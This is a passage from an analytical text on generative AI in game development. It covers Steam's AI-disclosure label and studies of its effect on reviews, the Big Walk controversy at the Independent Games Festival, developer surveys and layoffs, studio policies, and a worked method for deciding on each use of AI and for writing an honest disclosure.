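Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot. The consultancy Totally Human found that about 20 percent of the games released in the first part of 2025 disclosed AI, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use 'are up 800%' this year* (2025). That fits the Reddit count's 24.0 percent for the full year. Bazzaz and Cooper report only 10.3 percent for 2025, which is probably too low. They collected 5,970 flagged games by hand from SteamDB, a database of Steam's catalogue, when Totally Human had already found nearly 8,000, and they divided by a list that may include more than games.

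### What the label does to reviews

Zhang, whose study Bazzaz and Cooper summarise, examined 584 disclosures from games released in 2024, using software to group them by topic and then reading a selection closely. Developers most often disclosed using AI for voices, visual assets, translation and help with their workflow. Disclosures ranged from one vague phrase to a detailed account with reflections, because Valve sets no standard for length or detail. The study can't show whether developers described their use of AI accurately, and it leaves out those who disclosed nothing. The sample also predates the 2026 rewrite.

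The census by fragwyz suggests that disclosures are still vague and that their wording varies with commercial success. It compared 138 AI-flagged games that had at least a thousand reviews with 400 that had fewer than fifty. The median disclosure was 22 words long for the successful games and 13 for the others. Minimising words such as "assist" or "auxiliary" appeared in 59 percent of the successful games' disclosures and 41 percent of the others'. Studios with money at stake evidently word their disclosures more carefully, but this does not necessarily make them more open.

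The largest study of the effect on players is by Bazzaz and Cooper, who collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews. About a third were of games that disclose AI, and the rest were of games that players had tagged as using procedural generation. Reviewers recommended the AI-disclosing games 68.4 percent of the time and the procedural games 86.3 percent.

The two groups differ in price as well as technology. More of the AI-disclosing games are free, and the paid ones are cheaper, averaging $10.23 against $14.70 in the other group. In the AI group, 50.1 percent of reviews of free games are recommendations, against 78.9 percent for paid games. These figures imply that free games account for roughly 36 percent of the reviews in the AI group and 16 percent in the other. If free games had the same share of reviews in both groups, the gap in recommendation rates would shrink from 17.9 percentage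 points to about 12. Oddly, though, AI-disclosing games listed as "free-to-play" did slightly better than procedural ones in the breakdown by genre.

After adjusting for price, early access (selling a game before it is finished) and how long the reviewer had played, Bazzaz and Cooper got an odds ratio of 0.63. This means that AI-disclosing games got 0.63 times as many recommendations per negative review as otherwise similar procedural games. Without the adjustment, the ratio is about 0.34. The 0.63 appears to describe paid games, because the calculation handles free games with a separate term. For paid games, the share of reviews recommending the game falls from about 87 to about 81 percent, a noticeable drop but far smaller than the headline gap.

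The confidence interval, 0.62 to 0.64, is too narrow because it treats half a million reviews as independent when many are of the same game. The comparison group is also skewed towards games that players like. Players add the procedural tag themselves, usually to games where they noticed the feature and often because they enjoy it, whereas developers add the AI flag because a rule requires it. Two other counts compare AI-disclosing games with ordinary games. In the Reddit data, games with at least fifty reviews averaged 77 percent positive with a disclosure and 83 percent without. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found a median of 85.9 percent positive in a subsample of AI-disclosing games, which is about normal for Steam. Madanamootoo co-founded a platform that sells AI production planning to developers, so that result needs independent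 confirmation.

Bazzaz and Cooper also read 600 reviews that mention AI. Many reviewers took generated art as a sign that the developer hadn't cared, and it made them doubt the rest of the game. Others objected on principle, citing displaced artists and stolen training data, and a few recommended against games they had enjoyed. Only a small number raised the environment. Some reviewers praised games built around AI conversation, and others complained that a developer hadn't used AI to fix bad translations. The sample can't show how common each view is, because the researchers deliberately made 70 percent of it negative and took one highly upvoted review per game. Only 4.7 percent of the reviews of AI-disclosing games mentioned AI.

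The third study made a fairer comparison but was too small to settle much. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) compared AI-labelled games with unlabelled ones from the same Steam categories, each with 30 to 5,000 reviews, and counted words related to AI criticism in the negative reviews. The rate was 22.26 percent for labelled games and 17.20 percent for the others, a difference of 5.07 points after rounding. The 95 percent interval runs from −2.97 to 12.90, so the data are compatible with a large difference or with none.

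Only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to be in that comparison, against 70 labelled ones. The word list also includes "lazy", "sloppy" and "soulless", which players used to describe bad games long before generative AI. This may be why the unlabelled games scored as high as 17 percent. Some of those games may also have used AI without saying so, which would narrow the difference further.

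None of the three studies can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI. A game with clumsy generated art would get bad reviews even without a label. Researchers could get better evidence from games that added their flags long after release, by comparing reviews from just before and just after. Until someone does that, the most direct evidence is an earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, in which people played short *Super Mario Bros.* and *Sokoban* levels without knowing who or what made them. The players could barely tell AI-generated levels from human ones, but they rated the levels they believed to be AI-made as less fun and more frustrating.

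### *Big Walk*

Something like that experiment happened in November 2026 to *Big Walk*, a well-known cooperative game by the Australian studio House House that had been on sale since August. The studio had entered it for the 2027 Independent Games Festival (IGF) awards, which required entrants to declare any use of AI. House House declared that it had used language models to help fix errors late in development.

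The declaration caused a long argument among the judges. Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026), a blog post by one of them, describes a discussion thread about the game with around 150 comments, when a heated thread normally has about 15. On 9 November, 19 jurors published a statement that they would not vote for any game made with generative AI, which Plunkett (2026) reprints in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game That Uses*. The jurors list ecological harm first, then harm to the jobs of developers and artists, and they insist that their objections also apply to code because programming is creative work too. They also sided with developers whose employers had made them use the tools. The jurors don't name *Big Walk*, but LeBlanc (2026), in *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code*, reports that the game was one reason for the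 statement.

House House said publicly the next day that it estimated "well under 0.1%" of the game's code involved language models, and that it had used them for nothing else. Its main example was a bug that made the game run 50 percent slower for about 20 seconds around sunrise and sunset, because the graphics software was drawing shadows from objects far behind the player. The developers had read through the code and consulted an engineer at Unity, which makes the game's engine, before a chatbot suggested an approach. They revised it heavily, and the fix came to about ten lines. Popular AI notes that this is the size of one patch, not the total as some reports state, and that the studio gave no line count for the rest.

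GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reported that refunds and negative Steam reviews followed the developers' admission. The reviews later recovered, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics "need to get*. The game itself hadn't changed, so the negative reviews were a response to the news. The quick recovery suggests either that a minority felt strongly or that other players rallied to the studio, but review scores don't show which.

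The better evidence is that the festival did not disqualify the game, although Demonxz95 states in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk* that it did. The IGF had no rule on AI under which it could disqualify anyone. The judge who wrote the blog post says that each judge decided individually, and the 19 jurors' statement says that the IGF had confirmed they were free to vote by their own values. Popular AI found no ruling against the game as of 28 November. The error probably arose because somebody mistook the pledge for a decision by the festival.

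The pledge could still keep *Big Walk* from winning. Roughly seven to ten jurors choose the finalists in each category, so two or three withheld votes might be enough. The judge who wrote the blog post, and who also opposes AI in the awards, estimates that a third of the judging pool would not consider such games and thinks it unfair that developers pay to enter without knowing this. The jurors want the festival to exclude AI-generated work in future years, as *We feel responsible to push past defeatism* (Kerr, 2026) also reports.

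House House had not disclosed its chatbot use on Steam because it understood that Valve's rules didn't cover it, which was a reasonable reading of Valve's current wording. Its practical mistake was telling a room full of judges but not its customers, which made the chatbot use look like a secret when the news came out.

### Whether games should carry labels

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, is the best-known opponent of AI labels. In November 2025 he wrote that an AI tag is relevant to art exhibits, where authorship matters, and to marketplaces for digital content, where buyers need to know the rights. He argued that it makes no sense in game stores, because AI "will be involved in nearly all future production". He has also compared AI labels to disclosing which engine or programming language a developer used. Epic sells a game engine and runs a store that competes with Steam,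 so he has a commercial interest in the question, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Buyers learn nothing from a label that appears on every game, and Steam's flag, which appears on 49.9 percent of new releases, is becoming less informative each month. The flag still distinguishes some games among those with at least a thousand reviews, where 14 percent carry it. A label that has become too common can also be made more specific, as food packaging lists the amount of salt and not just its presence.

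The comparison with a game engine is weaker. Few players object morally to an engine, but many object to models trained on artists' work without consent. They don't have to prove the objection correct to have a claim to know whether a game used such models. A free-range label on eggs is likewise useful because shoppers can't taste the difference. Sweeney accepts that disclosure matters where people care about authorship, and the reviews show that some players care who made a game's art, much as gallery visitors do.

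Players have another reason to be told, which his argument doesn't cover. If a game sends what they type to another company, and a model answers with words nobody has reviewed, they need to know before they start typing. This would be true even if every game used AI.

A better objection is that labels hurt honest developers most. Bazzaz and Cooper cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, and less still when a third party exposed the use. If disclosure cost a studio 5 percent of its sales and exposure cost 15 percent, a studio that hid its use of AI would lose less on average whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three. That chance is high for generated art with six-fingered hands, but close to zero for ten lines of generated code unless somebody reveals it.

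A filter for generative AI on Steam would further discourage studios from disclosing its use, since games that disclose it would disappear entirely from some players' searches. If Valve adds one, it should let players filter by kind of use, so that a game with a machine-translated menu isn't hidden along with games made entirely of AI-generated content. Valve would also have to check some disclosures, which it could do at little expense by asking a random sample of studios for their working files.

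A ban on generative AI may still be useful even if nobody can check it. The judge on Possibility Space argues that a rule shows outsiders what a community stands for, that the community can cite it when someone breaks it, and that people who care about the community have more to lose by cheating. This argument is more convincing for a festival, which selects games by its own values, than for a store that sells to nearly everyone.

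Valve's narrower rule on code seems about right for the store page. A player can't see or hear a bug fix, and so many developers would now have to declare AI coding tools that players could no longer learn anything about the art from the flag. Players who share the 19 jurors' objection lose out, because for them the harm lies in how companies build the models and whom the models replace. A studio can easily inform them with a sentence about coding tools on its own website.

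### Writing the shopkeeper's disclosure

A typical bad disclosure for the shopkeeper would read like this:

> We may have used AI tools to help create some assets. Our team has carefully reviewed all content for quality.

"Some assets" could mean a barrel or the entire cast. "May have" suggests that the studio doesn't know or would rather not say. The second sentence is false, because nobody reviews what she says during play. The text also omits that the player's words go to another company.

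Given the history of the character so far, an honest version might be:

> We used generative AI for one character, the shopkeeper. People made everything else you see and hear. Our artist made her portrait by repainting an image from [generator]. [Language model] drafted 200 lines for her, and our writer kept 60 and rewrote most of those. The same model translated them into German and Japanese, and native speakers corrected the translations. A speech generator reads the lines in the voice of [performer], who agreed to this and was paid. The image and language models were trained partly on work that their makers took from the web without asking. You can also type your own questions to the shopkeeper. [Language model] writes her answers while you play, and nobody here reads them first. The model runs on [provider]'s servers, so [provider] receives what you type. We filter her answers, and you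 can report one with the button beside it. We delete conversations after 30 days unless you report them. You can switch off typed questions and still finish the game.

This disclosure is many times longer than the usual one, and most players will read only the first sentence, so that sentence has to be accurate by itself. A marketing department will want to cut the admission about training data, which neither Valve nor the EU requires. But the admission addresses a complaint that some reviewers make, and if a studio would be embarrassed to print it, that would be a reason to reconsider its choice of model.

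Each sentence of the disclosure needs a record to support it. The portrait's layered file shows the repainting, the saved drafts show what the writer changed, and the contract shows the performer's consent. The last sentence is the riskiest because it covers everyone, including freelancers, the translation agency and the sellers of the studio's asset packs. If the studio can't vouch for them all, it should say "as far as we know" and explain which parts it couldn't check. The publicity team needs to answer the same questions, as Jagex found in October 2026 when it had to admit that a trailer for *RuneScape* contained generative AI.

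A disclosure that understates the use of AI does more damage than a brief one. One reviewer in the sample that Bazzaz and Cooper read found a disclosure claiming that AI supplied only references and inspiration, in a game where characters had three fingers or more than five. Saying that an artist "repainted" the shopkeeper's portrait would be similarly misleading if the artist had only sharpened it.

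The studio should also put the notice about typed questions inside the game, just before the first conversation, because many players never read the store page. It should give the same account on its website and to festivals and journalists. When a patch changes the model or adds generated content, the studio must update the disclosure the same day, with the date and a line on what changed. Some players compare store pages with archived copies, and an undated edit looks to them like an attempt to hide something.

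## Deciding whether and where a studio uses generative AI

People who make games disagree, often within the same studio, about whether to use generative AI and for which tasks. Their views depend a good deal on their jobs.

### What developers do and think

The Game Developers Conference (GDC) surveys people in the industry every year. It asks whether they use generative AI tools at work, and whether the technology is having a positive, mixed or negative impact on the game industry. Two editions came out in 2026 because GDC moved publication from the start of the year to the end, as Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, explains. Use rose from 36 percent in the January edition to 40 percent in November. Opinion has changed much more since 2024:

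| GDC report | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| January 2026 | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| November 2026 | 8% | 35% | 55% |

The November figures come from GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*, and most of the earlier ones come from GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). The question is about the industry, so a programmer who likes her coding assistant may still answer "negative" because of layoffs or the large number of cheap games being released on Steam.

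The jump from 30 to 52 percent coincided with a redesign of the survey. GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs* reports that GDC began tailoring the questions to each respondent and changed the survey so much that year-on-year comparisons are doubtful, though GDC's own report includes them. GDC also invited more executives, marketers and investors. Executives and business staff were the most favourable groups, with 19 percent of each calling the impact positive, so adding them should have improved the average. The redesign may therefore hide part of the decline in opinion.

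Opinion hardly changed between the two 2026 editions. Among respondents who chose one of the three answers in the table, 58 percent answered negatively in January and 56 percent in November. These respondents made up 89 percent of the total in January and 98 percent in November.

None of these samples is random. GDC's surveys had about 2,300 respondents in January and 2,600 in November, and 63 percent of the November respondents live in the United States. Outside the US, 44 percent use generative AI tools, which implies that about 38 percent do in the US.

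Figures for use differ widely between surveys. Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026) describes one by the Game Developer Collective and the research firm Omdia, in which use fell from 36 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure is close to GDC's for game studios, where 30 percent of people used the tools in the January edition. GDC's overall figure is higher because it includes publishers, support teams and marketing firms, where 58 percent did.

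The consultancy Vivrato interviewed 101 senior studio leaders, and 94 percent said their studio used AI in at least one stage of production. According to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026), Vivrato's definition of AI includes software that predicts when players will quit, and a studio could be counted even if only one programmer used AI. When Vivrato asked how deeply AI was built into production, 52 percent of the leaders gave a score of 3 out of 10 or lower.

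Developers who use generative AI mostly use it for work players don't see. In GDC's November survey, 73 percent of them used it for research or brainstorming, 56 percent for writing or debugging code, and 8 percent (about 3 percent of everyone surveyed) for final art and other finished assets.

### Artists, writers, programmers and managers

In the January edition of GDC's survey, 64 percent of visual and technical artists said generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, as did 63 percent of designers and writers and 59 percent of programmers. With a few hundred people in each group, chance could explain a gap of five points, so the figures don't show that programmers are less likely than artists to see the impact as negative.

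Use differs more clearly by rank. In the same survey, 47 percent of upper management used the tools, compared with 36 percent of studio directors and 29 percent of staff below them. Managers write more emails and summaries, which the tools do well, and they seldom see what a model produces in their own craft. They also usually decide which tools the studio adopts.

Developers at larger studios feel more pressure to use AI. *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) reports that in November, 27 percent of developers at AAA studios, which make the most expensive games, felt encouraged or pressed to use it, compared with 9 percent at independent studios. In January, only 6 percent of respondents said their company required AI tools, while 28 percent said their use was optional and 16 percent said the company allowed none.

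In interviews for *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026), more than 30 developers, with credits from *Dragon Age* to *Marvel Rivals*, gave the reasons behind these numbers. About two dozen were independents. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* reports that they saw AI as a threat to their reputation, a legal risk they couldn't afford, a trap for people starting their careers, or impractical. People often expect independents to welcome AI because they have so little money. Bradley Boothe, one of the two developers of *Queen's Domain*, asked why anyone would skip making things when "making things is the whole point".

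These interviews probably overstate the opposition. Independent developers who use AI have good reason not to tell a journalist, and a game designer in California told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." Ahmed's interviews, by contrast, found plenty of individual use at both large and small studios. Some solo developers accept only limited use. One in Washington State told GDC that they can't compete without some AI but refuse to put its output in the game.

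The evidence on early-career developers is thinner. *Is Resistance Futile?* (Boucher, Smith and Telliel, 2024) found ethical scepticism among them, as well as doubts about whether the tools work. Of about 50 students in GDC's January survey, 57 percent called generative AI's impact negative, though with so few people the true figure could range from the low forties to about 70 percent. Three-quarters worried about finding a job. Their worry is reasonable because beginners learn on small bugs, simple props and minor characters, which studios find easiest to hand to a model. In November several respondents raised a related fear, that people who rely on AI will lose skills they already have.

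### Layoffs

Many game workers blame AI for the industry's job losses, but the timing doesn't fit AI as the main cause. Madanamootoo and Alla put the losses at about 8,500 in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025, with an estimated 4,600 more in 2026 as of July. The cuts began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and peaked in 2024, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. A more common explanation is that companies hired heavily and bought studios during the pandemic, then found that the extra demand didn't last.

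GDC's January survey asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their company had given, and let them choose up to three. Restructuring was the most common at 43 percent, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38 percent each. Only 6 percent chose automation or AI. But the reasons companies gave may not be the real ones. A company that replaced its testers with software might call the change restructuring, and a company that wanted to impress investors might credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. Madanamootoo and Alla conclude that the available evidence can't settle AI's role. This conclusion suits Madanamootoo's AI business, but it seems right for the industry as a whole.

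More recent layoff figures don't isolate the effect of AI either. In GDC's November report, 34 percent of respondents had lost a job in the previous two years, up from 28 percent in January. The figure was 39 percent in the United States and 26 percent elsewhere, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. People without work have more reason to answer the survey, so the true shares are probably lower. 林 (2026), in *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場*, adds that 68 percent of respondents at AAA studios reported layoffs at their company, against 14 percent at new independent studios. AAA staff also feel the most pressure to use AI. But a company short of money may cut staff and buy AI tools for the same reason, so the overlap doesn't show that the tools caused the layoffs.

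Layoff counts also leave out the most plausible way for AI to reduce paid work, which is that studios hire fewer freelancers. A studio that generates its barrel textures no longer commissions the artist who used to paint them, and the same goes for translators and for actors who record minor parts. Studios don't announce this, and it hardly shows up in surveys of employees.

Generative AI could also affect producers, who plan and schedule a game's development. Madanamootoo and Alla report that their platform writes a production plan in about five minutes for less than 60 cents, compared with the $2,400 to $4,800 they estimate for a producer's time. They didn't measure the quality of the plans or whether any producer lost work, and someone with a producer's experience still has to notice when a plan is unrealistic.

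### What companies have decided

Hooded Horse, which publishes the strategy game *Manor Lords*, bans AI-generated assets in its contracts with developers. Its chief executive, Tim Bender, calls this a matter of ethics rather than publicity. He says the contract covers only assets, although Techdirt's *Game Publisher Bans Working With Devs That Use Any AI* (2026) treats the policy as a ban on all AI use. He recommends that developers also keep AI out of the rest of the process, because they use generated images as placeholders and forget to replace them. He expects the ban to fail sometimes, for instance when an outside artist slips something in, and commits to removing and replacing the asset, which is easier to uphold than a promise that no AI will ever get through.

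AI-generated placeholders have caused trouble for other studios. Sandfall Interactive released *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* in 2025 with a few generated textures that it soon patched out, and the Indie Game Awards later withdrew two prizes. In June 2026 the developer of *1666: Amsterdam* apologised for AI material in the game's free prologue. *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* (Gerblick, 2026) reports that the developer called this an "oversight" and promised that the full game will contain no AI-generated assets. The promise will be hard to keep unless the studio also changes how it tracks files, because someone who missed the first image may miss the next.

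*Gamers don't want it* (Wood, 2026) reports that Pocketpair, the Japanese studio behind *Palworld*, doesn't use generative AI because its players dislike AI and its artists like doing the work themselves. The artists' preference would remain a reason even if players stopped caring, and it also makes the policy easier to enforce, since the people who could break the rule don't want to.

Saber Interactive divides its games by who owns the characters. GamingBolt's *Saber Interactive is Not Using Generative AI for Licensed Games* reports that its chief creative officer, Tim Willits, ruled out generative AI in *Warhammer 40,000: Space Marine 3*, *Jurassic Park Survival* and other licensed titles, while the studio experiments with it in its own *Rideshare "Stimulator"*. Willits doesn't explain the division, but licence holders usually have a say in how a studio uses their characters, and they have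 the most to lose if nobody owns the material. The policy may well satisfy them, but it did nothing for the studio's own staff. A former writer on *Rideshare* said publicly that AI had taken their job, and Saber's chief executive made the dispute worse by insulting the writer in public. Willits said the studio would drop the experiment if players disliked it, but he gave no threshold or date.

The clearest case of broad adoption is Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*. In October 2025 it declared itself an "AI first" company and budgeted about 100 billion won, roughly $70 million, for a GPU cluster. Within weeks it froze most hiring and offered its Korean staff money to resign. 林 notes that some players called for a boycott after reports that the company was replacing people with AI. Whatever the tools have done for Krafton's games, announcing a company-wide AI plan and then cutting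 jobs was a mistake. That order makes it hard to persuade people that the two are unrelated, and the company committed to AI before it knew which uses work.

Some studios have already changed their minds about using AI. Charles Cecil, who runs the studio behind the *Broken Sword* adventure games, has called it "an expensive mistake" (cited in Woodbridge and O'Hare, *Dream Machine*, 2026).

### A procedure for one use at a time

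A studio can start by describing the proposed use in one sentence that names the tool, the task, the inputs, and what reaches players. "AI for art" is too broad to judge because it covers both removing a stray object from a painting and generating every character.

The studio then fills in the same headings for every use. Woodbridge and O'Hare suggest a shorter test for any policy or contract, covering agency, attribution, access and audience. It is easy to remember but has no heading for energy, which they acknowledge the book covers only briefly. The table below covers the four concerns, the benefit and the effect on staff for three uses the hypothetical studio might consider.

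| | Debugging code | Concept art for the shopkeeper | Live dialogue for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Hours saved on stubborn bugs | About two days of an artist's time | Answers to questions that no writer foresaw |
| Rights | Low risk of copying; confidential code may leave the studio | Artists didn't consent to the training; the studio owns only its own changes | Nobody owns her replies; players can coax out protected text |
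| Energy | 6 Wh for a chat of 20 short messages; 1.4 kWh for a day of heavy agent use | Under 144 Wh, once | 62 kWh a day |
| Bias | Very little | Visible, so the artist can correct it | Needs an audit after every change |
| Traceability | High, because a programmer can read and test the fix | High if the artist saves the raw image | Low without logs and a pinned model version |
| Staff | Beginners may lose practice | Replaces paid work | Fewer recording sessions; more testing |
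| Who decides | Lead programmer | The concept artists | Creative director; the writer and the head of player support can each veto |
| Stop if | A month's trial shows no saving, or nobody can explain a fix | A raw image gets into a build, or the artists ask to stop | She uses a slur, quotes prices more than 2 percent apart between groups, or loses her model version |

Adding up a score for each row doesn't work, because low energy use can't make up for a voice cloned without permission. Some entries, such as unlawful copying or a performer's refusal, should rule out a use of generative AI however good the others look. The remaining rows list drawbacks that people can reasonably weigh against the benefit.

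The benefit row needs a measurement because people judge their own speed badly. In 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the reason to time people still holds. A studio can randomly assign a few dozen similar tasks, half with the tool and half without, and include the time spent on corrections.

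The person who decides whether a studio uses generative AI shouldn't be the one whose budget gains from adopting it. In most studios that would be a manager, and GDC's figures show that managers are the most inclined to use AI. Giving a veto to the staff whose work changes is a crude correction, but it still allows adoption, since an artist who wants the tool can ask for it.

The studio has to decide in advance what condition would make it stop using the model, who will check that condition, and when. It also has to be able to switch the model off without breaking the game. If the main quest depends on live conversation with the model, that isn't possible, and the studio will find reasons to ignore its own condition.

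### Three decisions

Debugging is the easiest use of generative AI to approve. The fix is short, a programmer can test it, and the model's code is easy to replace. The main risk is exposing confidential code, which the right business account mostly prevents. A game design teacher in Panama who answered GDC's survey lets students use AI for code as long as they can explain how the result works and why. A studio could apply the same rule to beginners, and could also ask people to try fixing the bug themselves first, as the developers of *Big Walk* did. Developers who object to AI on principle should be free to refuse without it counting against them. The studio loses little by allowing this if AI saves as little time there as it does in most teams.

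Concept art is a harder case because most of what the studio saves is pay that artists lose. Suppose an artist charges $400 a day and needs three days to explore faces for a shopkeeper, and a generator cuts this to one day. The studio saves $800, but it gets a portrait it only partly owns and an AI disclosure on its store page, which some players will hold against the whole game. That is a poor bargain for one character. With 200 characters, the studio would have a much stronger reason to use the tool because it would save $160,000, but artists would lose 400 days of paid work.

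A studio can face objections to generative AI even if it uses the images only internally. In December 2025 the head of Larian Studios, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, said that staff used AI to explore early ideas and that none of the output was meant to ship. Players and artists objected, and in January 2026 Larian said it would stop using generative AI for concept art. On this evidence the hypothetical studio shouldn't have generated the shopkeeper's portrait, however carefully it repainted the image and disclosed its use of AI afterwards. It would be different if the concept artists asked for the tool, say to try twenty lighting set-ups on a sketch they had already drawn, because the studio would own the drawing and the artist would still have the job.

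Live dialogue can do something a writer can't, because no writer can prepare for every question. It therefore displaces less work than the portrait does, although a studio that generates all its minor characters will book fewer actors. It is also by far the most demanding use. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, the character's 168 million tokens a day would cost $84, or about $31,000 a year, for as long as people keep playing. A game that players buy once has no continuing income to cover this. The studio also needs the logs, the audits and somebody to answer complaints.

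A trial makes more sense than an immediate yes or no. The studio could let a few hundred volunteers type questions to the character for a month, with the sixty written lines as the fallback, and record how many people talk to her more than once. If fewer than one in ten do, the written lines were enough, and the studio has spent at most about $84 a day to find out. If players love her, the studio can widen the trial and repeat the audit. Either way, the sixty lines have to stay in the game so that the studio can switch off the model if she says something unforgivable.

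### A total ban or a judgement for each use

The best argument for a total ban is that judging each use separately leads to bad decisions even when each judgement looks sensible. A studio allows AI for placeholder art, then for background props because the placeholders looked fine, then for minor characters because the deadline moved. Eventually it stops hiring junior artists without anyone having decided to. The people making these judgements are mostly managers, who like the tools more than their staff do and feel less of the harm. A ban removes these temptations and is easy to understand. It also suits people who object to how companies built the models, since they consider every use equally wrong. About 30 percent of the 1,600 people who explained their reasons to GDC in January opposed using AI in any capacity. Their main worries were the source of the data, energy use and job losses.

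The best argument for judging each use separately is that the harms differ too much for one rule. A suggestion that helps a programmer find a bug takes no paid work from anyone and uses less electricity than a few minutes of play, while a cloned voice can take away a living actor's work. Banning both protects the actor no better than banning cloned voices alone, and it leaves the bug in the game. A total ban also does the most harm to people who benefit most from using the tools privately, such as the neurodivergent marketing consultant who told GDC that AI helps to break big ideas into manageable tasks. Compliance is nearly impossible to check, because so much ordinary software now includes AI and a total ban encourages the hidden use that Belitz and Hembt warn about.

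Timothy Geigner adds in the Techdirt article that AI's present faults don't show what it will be like later. This is true but is a weak argument against a ban, since a publisher can drop the ban from next year's contracts. Lifting a ban is easier than replacing a pipeline built around a model or rebuilding a lost art department.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the wrong lies in making the model or in using it. A studio that believes every model trained on scraped work is tainted should ban such models outright and accept slower debugging, because no row in the table can change that. Few studios hold this belief consistently, since many forbid AI art but use AI for code. For them, a more honest policy is a short list of things the studio never does, with a named person deciding everything else case by case. The list might forbid raw generated images in any build, including as placeholders,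 and the use of any voice without its owner's consent.

The right policy also depends on the studio's size. A four-person studio can ban generative AI entirely, because its members will know if one of them breaks the ban. A company with 500 staff and 30 outside contractors can't know, so it does better to ban the few uses it can detect in its own files and judge the rest case by case.
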